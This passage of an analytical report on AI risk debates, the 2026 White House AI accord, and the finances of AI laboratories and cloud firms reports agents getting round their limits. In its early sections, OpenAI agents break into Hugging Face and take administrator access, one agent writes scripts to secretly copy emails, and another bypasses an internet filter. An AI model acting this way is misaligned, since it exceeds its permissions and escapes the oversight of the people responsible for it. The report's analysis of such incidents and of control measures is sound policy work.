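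They argue that the incidents support another of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour will appear while it is still fairly harmless. OpenAI's agents were bad at covering their tracks, did limited damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. That is a reasonable reading of what happened in July, but the preceding months fit the prediction less well. Early warnings help only if the people who see them respond, and the paperclip example assumes that owners shut down and redesign a machine when it misbehaves. Some OpenAI staff noticed agents getting round their limits in May, but in July the company rebuilt one service and restarted its tests.

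The incidents also exposed a limit of the argument from slow adoption, because a laboratory can use a new model internally before any customer does. If most of the danger arises inside laboratories, how quickly hospitals or law firms adopt AI doesn't matter much. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the 2025 essay, in which AI improves through repeated use in the outside world, with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment.

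The computer scientist Stuart Russell earlier said that his existential fears did not concern current systems, but he now says that loss of control is already happening. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (November 2026), he describes agents taking over a large part of OpenAI's computers after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gives a narrower account, in which agents gained administrator access to one research cluster. Even in that account, the agents acted inside the company that built them, so the incident did not depend on wider adoption.

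The newspaper also reports a smaller incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this may have been an unintended effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The incident supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for limiting what agents can do, since a limit on where email can go would block such copying whatever led the agent to attempt it.

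### Whether AI research will speed itself up

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk he gave in July, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is reassuring about jobs, but it leaves open what a much more capable system could do inside the laboratory.

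The 2025 essay gives reasons to expect gradual change. AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so its share of the work may keep growing without a single moment when a runaway loop begins. More research may also not bring proportionally more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. AI agents could add to this problem if they wrote thousands of papers refining the methods everyone already uses.

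Few studies have yet tested AI directly as a researcher. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, discusses two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that agents can carry out experiments before they can reliably judge the value of the results.

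The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). In his reading, OpenAI's models have not clearly improved on the company's own real research tasks. Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of its research work, but it has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. These findings are compatible, because taking over a quarter of the work would fall far short of doubling the pace. The lack of a doubling is therefore evidence that a runaway loop had not started, but it doesn't rule one out at much higher levels of automation.

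Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, objects more fundamentally that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (quoted in Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Even if both are right, AI research could still speed up, because that would require systems that are very good at programming and experiments, not ones that understand the world as people do. Their doubts are a stronger argument against predictions that current methods will soon produce a machine better than people at everything.

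### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. These dates are far later than those in the laboratories' warnings.

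Part of the difference comes from the definition. FRI asked about systems that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could transform research or hacking decades before it meets that standard. Easier definitions produce earlier dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus for this reason. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

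FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. That is a fairly good defence of their forecasts about the economy, but not of their forecasts about what AI can do. They have already admitted misjudging its progress in hacking, and the persuasion results went further than they seem to have expected. Sceptics who misjudged what models could do two years ahead are less credible when they forecast the limits of AI over ten years.

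### The objection from present harms

Some critics think the debate about catastrophe is a distraction. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) lists dangers that he thinks urgently need laws, including fraud, sexual images of children, violations of artists' copyright, and faked videos that undermine elections. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that talk of existential threats can obscure such problems, intentionally or not. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the University of Oxford, has made a similar objection.

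Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. In their 2025 essay, they write that inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that their case against drastic restrictions doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

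The objection is about priorities, so it can't show that the larger dangers are small. A government can prosecute fraud and also inspect AI laboratories, much as it pays for both hospitals and flood defences. The critics would have a stronger case if they showed that extinction warnings had delayed particular laws or taken money from particular regulators. This could have happened, because legislators have limited time, but Ball's examples are mostly about how journalists and politicians talk.

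Ball also complains that phrases like "gone rogue" shift responsibility from companies to machines. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the break-in on OpenAI's poor security. She argues that the AI was not out of control, because staff could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention. This is fair criticism of OpenAI, but it is less reassuring about AI, because staff can only step in if they know they need to, and OpenAI took more than a week to learn that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

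## The White House accord and what leaders know

Governments have the same problem OpenAI had in July, because they can act on a danger only if they hear about it and take it seriously. The clearest test of the US government so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and requires little. Officials had heard a good deal about the danger by then, so ignorance explains only part of the accord's weakness.

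### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
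2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

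Nobody can enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim to" have the board committee meet.

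Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls are working as intended. Suppose a company reviews its agents' internet traffic once a day and never misses a review. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even though a group of agents could break into another company between reviews. Someone also has to assess whether daily reviews are frequent enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor.

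Each company also chooses its own auditor. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless ones can undercut those who do the work properly. He has a business interest in such rules, but the problem is real, since a company that wants a clean report has a reason to hire a less thorough auditor.

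The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. According to a New York Times report that Duball describes, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them. A committee that heard directly from the internal team could have overruled the executives. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit, tell the government about an incident or stop training a model that fails.

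The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The firm also warns that the companies' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, so companies that want to slow down together may hesitate without a law that allows it.

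### What US leaders had been told

The White House had acknowledged some of the danger months earlier. In his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", but in the same opening paragraphs he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

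More warnings followed over the summer. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed their letter to the government. On 23 September, Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*. Leaders could also read about the conditions for a severe loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The day before the signing, Reuters reported that Anthropic had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. The prospectus also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

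Members of Congress had less information. In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that legislators needed to see the framework while writing their own rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete.

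Even the administration can't count on hearing about every incident. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton discusses a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He cited the case as a reason to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

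### Ignorance, disbelief and other priorities

A leader who does little about a danger may not know about it, may have heard of it but not believe it, or may believe it but care more about something else. Critics who say that leaders "underestimate" AI often mean only that leaders don't know about the danger, but the remedy depends on which explanation is correct.

A legislator who has never seen the results of a safety test needs incident reports, inspectors and staff who can interpret them. Markwayne Mullin's reliance on an acquaintance's theory about the November outages suggests that some cabinet members need the same help. More reports would do little to persuade a minister who has read the existing ones and thinks they are exaggerated. It might help to agree in advance which test result would change the minister's mind, and to have someone the minister trusts run the test. Stuart Russell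 told AFP in Gulf News that he fears governments will otherwise wait for a "Chernobyl-scale disaster".

Better evidence wouldn't necessarily persuade a president to restrict AI if he already accepts that the danger is serious but thinks losing to China would be worse. He might accept restrictions if China accepted them too and each side could check that the other was complying. Otherwise, legislators could make the decision instead.

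Trump's own explanation is mostly about priorities. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September, in a recording included in NPR's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Yet his administration has delayed some releases on security grounds and is talking to China about the risks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent said before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the two governments would discuss how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and alert each other to serious incidents. The administration would have little reason to set up such a channel if it thought the danger was imaginary.

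Leaders also show signs of not believing the warnings, at least those about loss of control. After signing the accord, Trump said he believed frontier models would be used for good, adding, "And when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them." He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would do it. Law enforcement is a sensible response to a criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital, but no criminal told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and arresting people is a poor way to stop software that is already running. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a similar focus on foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law in the Justice Department's own AI task force, announced in November.

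Other members of the administration describe the problem differently. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," which covers agents that act without orders. Vice President JD Vance sounded calmer after the November outages. Head Topics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* quotes him as saying, "We don't see a crisis coming down," though he added that the government had to prepare for everything. He may have been talking only about the outages. Politicians choose their public words partly for effect, so these remarks are weak evidence of what they privately believe.

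The government's chip policy is a better guide to its priorities. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which can be used to train AI, to approved Chinese customers. It would presumably have been reluctant to do so if beating China came before everything else. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The sales might have kept Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but they would also have helped those companies catch up. Commercial interests therefore seem to compete with safety too, and an agreement with China would not remove them.

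### The case against slowing down

Rivalry with China is still a serious argument against a pause. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, the most capable systems might come from laboratories that Americans could neither inspect nor regulate. The risk depends on the size of the lead. A country with an eight-month lead could pause for three months to work on safety and still be five months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a few extra weeks of testing.

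Slowing AI development could also lead to deaths. If AI helped to develop a drug that saved 50,000 lives a year, a slowdown that delayed the drug by a year would mean 50,000 more deaths. Critics of AI companies sometimes overlook this. But pausing the training of new models wouldn't stop anyone from using existing ones, which most businesses have barely begun to do. A pause would do the most harm in fields such as medical research, where a better model might make a discovery that current models can't.

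Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Legislators can solve much of this problem by exempting small developers, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Preventing large companies from writing the standards to suit themselves is harder, and the accord leaves standards to regular meetings of six such companies.

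Zuckerberg thinks companies can manage the problem individually. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He called the accord "a start" and wrote that it should give people more confidence in the labs' technology, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

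Huang went further, saying after the meeting that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that the industry was also creating technology to make AI safer. He is right that safety work can depend on better AI, for example when one model monitors thousands of others. But a company has to choose between safety and speed whenever a model is ready to sell and its tests are unfinished, as Meta did when it delayed Muse. Huang also sells chips to most of the companies that would have to slow down.

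### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI restarted training under tighter controls after its two-week halt in August, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

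Anthropic's pauses were narrower, and its other work continued. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions caused delays and cost money, which is evidence that executives take at least some dangers seriously. But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart. Anthropic had promised more in its earlier pledge, which it replaced in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

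Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for one company, but it would work badly as a general rule. If two laboratories a month apart both discovered the same dangerous tendency in their newest models, neither would have a significant lead, so the rule would let both carry on just when the pressure to cut corners was greatest. The accord doesn't solve this, because the signatories did not agree on any finding that would make them all stop.

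### Governments that chose binding rules

Other governments had heard much the same warnings and reached different decisions. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the EU has also worried about burdening industry, and a law that came into force in July postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

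Several American states have also passed laws. Illinois legally requires safety audits, the kind of check that companies promised in the accord. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses the worry about careless ones. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

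Trump has tried to stop states from making their own AI laws. Companies can reasonably complain about having to follow different rules in each state, but a ban on state laws without a federal replacement would leave the accord as the main restraint on frontier developers in the United States.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

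That figure doesn't show that most voters fear losing control of AI, because the poll combined AI with data centres. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, WilmerHale, says that candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could respond to those concerns with several AI laws that don't address the safety of frontier models.

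Some members of Congress want to regulate frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require companies to manage risks and undergo independent evaluation. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and ban the development of superintelligence. Democrats and Republicans have also formed an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members so far.

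The main obstacle is the president, who said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On current numbers, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this constraint because he thinks it favours light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Sanders hasn't given up on persuading Trump, who he told NPR "changes his mind every day."

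Mandatory incident reporting looks like the easiest point of agreement, since Clayton is considering it and Trahan's bill would expand it. Clayton's task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027.

Congress can learn a good deal before then without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to find out how companies test their models and whether the federal AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, still has the staff and independence to do its work. Subpoenas could give legislators the test results and internal warnings they have lacked. They would do less to change the president's mind, since he has already heard the warnings and puts the race with China first.

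## The accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies

The second claim, that the investment boom could end abruptly, depends largely on whether revenue from AI can cover the cost of chips and data centres. Results for the third quarter of 2026 (July to September) were mixed. Anthropic came close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. The four largest American cloud companies made large profits, but three of them spent more on new assets than their businesses generated in cash.

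### The laboratories' results

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its share-listing prospectus, which it filed with the US markets regulator and amended on 2 November. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from documents it shared with investors on 10 November and The Wall Street Journal saw, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

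An operating loss is the amount by which a company's running costs exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its investments. An "adjusted" figure also leaves out some costs that the company chooses to exclude, often the shares it gives to staff. The Anthropic figures below come from the amended prospectus, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

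| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
| Full operating result, third quarter | not published | loss of $567 million |

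Headlines often compare OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion with Anthropic's full loss of $567 million. OpenAI's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of shares for staff, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report. Including those shares brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's figure includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme. Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones.

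Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but about $94 billion of that came mainly from the rise in its own valuation. Investors had lent the company money through convertible notes, which are loans they can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss, although no money leaves it. A rise in Anthropic's value can also appear as profit at companies that have invested in it. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic, nearly twice the operating income from all of Amazon's own businesses.

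OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by about half in three months, but the growth brought little profit. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. Its margin still improved, because its costs had previously been about $2.50 for each dollar of sales. Anthropic's costs rose by about 94 cents for each extra dollar of sales. Some of this money pays for training the next model. A laboratory could cut that training and look more profitable for a while, but it would then be selling an older model against its rivals' newer ones.

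### How $10 billion a quarter became $70 billion a year

Quarterly revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, but press reports in late September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion. In October the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

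The $40 billion and $50 billion figures can both be correct if revenue grew during the quarter. For example, if OpenAI took in $2.6 billion in July, $3.2 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September, the quarter's total would be $10 billion. Multiplying that by four gives $40 billion a year, while multiplying September's revenue by twelve gives about $50 billion.

The other $20 billion came from investors trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI leaves such sales out or counts only its own share. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors tried to restate OpenAI's figures by Anthropic's method and got $40 billion for August. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized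 revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports that they then heard revenue had grown by 70% and applied that growth to the $40 billion. The result is $68 billion, the figure the broadcaster CNBC had reported.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Reuters reported in Business Standard that OpenAI itself had indicated a figure near $70 billion at an investor event. A source told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). In either case, OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business, but shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI companies fell on the news. This suggests that some investors had relied on the number without knowing how it was defined.

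Anthropic's run rates have been closer to its actual revenue. In its May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its run rate had passed $47 billion, and its second-quarter revenue works out at $46 billion a year. The run rate reportedly passed $65 billion in July, and third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year.

Those last two numbers also suggest that growth slowed during the summer. If Anthropic earned a twelfth of $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion, it averaged about $5.8 billion in August and September, a run rate of $69 billion. Reuters' sources had expected $100 billion by the end of the year. The $69 billion estimate is rough, because a company can calculate a run rate from its best few weeks. But the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) notes that quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

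The accounting difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales they handle, and those sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If both proportions have stayed the same, subtracting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about 8%, to $15.6 billion.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments running until 2045, almost all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur about half, $447.5 billion, before December 2030, an average of about $107 billion a year. Its annualised third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, so it can't meet these commitments at its current size.

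The growth Anthropic needs is plausible, though. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure cost it 58% of its revenue. For $107 billion to be the same share, its annual revenue would have to be about $184 billion, or 2.7 times the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% every quarter, it would reach that level in about eight months. At 47% a year, it would take a little over two and a half years, and Anthropic would have to cover the shortfall with investors' money until then.

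Some of the $895.4 billion may not be fixed. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that either side can cancel a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Being able to cancel would help Anthropic if demand disappointed, but SpaceX could also cancel and sell the capacity to somebody else. Anthropic has to choose between long contracts, which are cheaper but must be paid even if customers don't come, and short ones, which helped push it into a loss in the third quarter.

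Investors are betting on much more growth than the commitments require. Before the prospectus was public, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. It would also have to keep 40–50% of that revenue after paying the direct costs of its service. Reuters then estimated that the November share sale would value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic was worth $150 billion. These estimates can differ by a factor of nine because most of the value depends on revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned.

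Some of the money in the share sale was circular. Playtech lists seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They all make chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic spends more.

### What the cloud companies spend

The four largest American cloud companies will spend about $730 billion on capital assets in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027, according to JM Financial, a brokerage cited by NDTV Profit (2026). The 2026 figure is close to the total of the companies' own plans, roughly $735 billion, though the comparison is inexact because Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

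The table's cash figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The annual targets come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, except for Meta's, which comes from Expansión's *La IA no es un negocio rentable* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Full-year capex target |
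|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | up to $145 billion |

The quarterly total rose to $207 billion from $113 billion a year earlier. Amazon had by far the largest shortfall. Its free cash flow for the twelve months to September was −$42.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), so most of the outflow came in a single quarter.

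Other totals in the press cover different groups of companies. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) gives more than $1 trillion for 2027 because it adds Oracle and uses higher forecasts. The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion, but it counts nine companies, four of them Chinese. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists them.

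All these forecasts have also kept changing. Mint found that analysts had raised their estimates of the five companies' 2027 spending by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Saxena (2026) reports in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that in September an analyst expected the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. On JM Financial's figures, spending would exceed nine-tenths of that $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027.

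So far the companies have covered most of the cost from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash and spent $556.9 billion on capital assets, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). That left a shortfall of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. They have saved money by cutting share buybacks by 83%, but they can't make that saving again.

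The richest of them could sustain such shortfalls for some time. Alphabet ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and easily sold securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). If it kept falling short by $9.1 billion a quarter, as it did in the third, that money would last about seven years. But Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, and it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the quarter. Lenders are more worried about Meta. The credit rating agency S&P has changed its outlook for the company from stable to negative, citing uncertainty about its spending and doubts that it can make money from its AI investments.

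### How long the chips last

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter in which it ran short of cash. Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026) explains why. The company pays for a data centre now, but its accounts spread the cost over the years in which it expects to use the building and equipment, which is called depreciation. Only a small part of today's spending is therefore deducted from current profits, and the rest will reduce profits in later years.

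A company's reported profits depend heavily on how long it expects its chips to last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, or $20 billion a year if it assumes three. It pays the chip maker the same amount either way, but its profits in the first three years are $10 billion a year higher under the longer assumption.

Cloud companies have generally assumed that their servers last five or six years. Sceptics, including the investor Michael Burry, think two or three years is more realistic for AI chips. Few of the chips will physically fail that soon, but newer ones may do the same work with so much less electricity that nobody will pay much to use the old ones. If the sceptics are right, the cloud companies are overstating their current profits and will have to write off chips early.

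The companies' best defence is that old chips can do easier work. Training a frontier model takes the newest chips, but older ones can often handle inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that inference already brings in well over half of the AI revenue of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The high prices that Anthropic paid for short-term capacity also suggest that there are customers for chips of most ages during a shortage. Those prices are weaker evidence of what a four-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up, which is what the two sides disagree about.

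### What $730 billion would have to earn

The dispute affects how much the cloud companies must earn to get their money back. Suppose they want to recover the $730 billion in equal annual amounts, with a return of 10% a year. The standard formula for a loan repayment gives the amount:

annual amount = $730 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

where n is the number of years that the assets stay useful. Over five years, the companies need about $193 billion a year. Over three years, they need about $294 billion. This is cash left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, so their revenue would have to be higher.

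Both results are upper bounds for the chip lifetimes they assume, because part of the money buys buildings and power equipment that last much longer than chips. For illustration, if 60% of the money went on chips and 40% on buildings that last 20 years, the companies would need about $150 billion a year with five-year chips and $210 billion with three-year chips. Some of Amazon's spending also pays for warehouses, which have little to do with AI.

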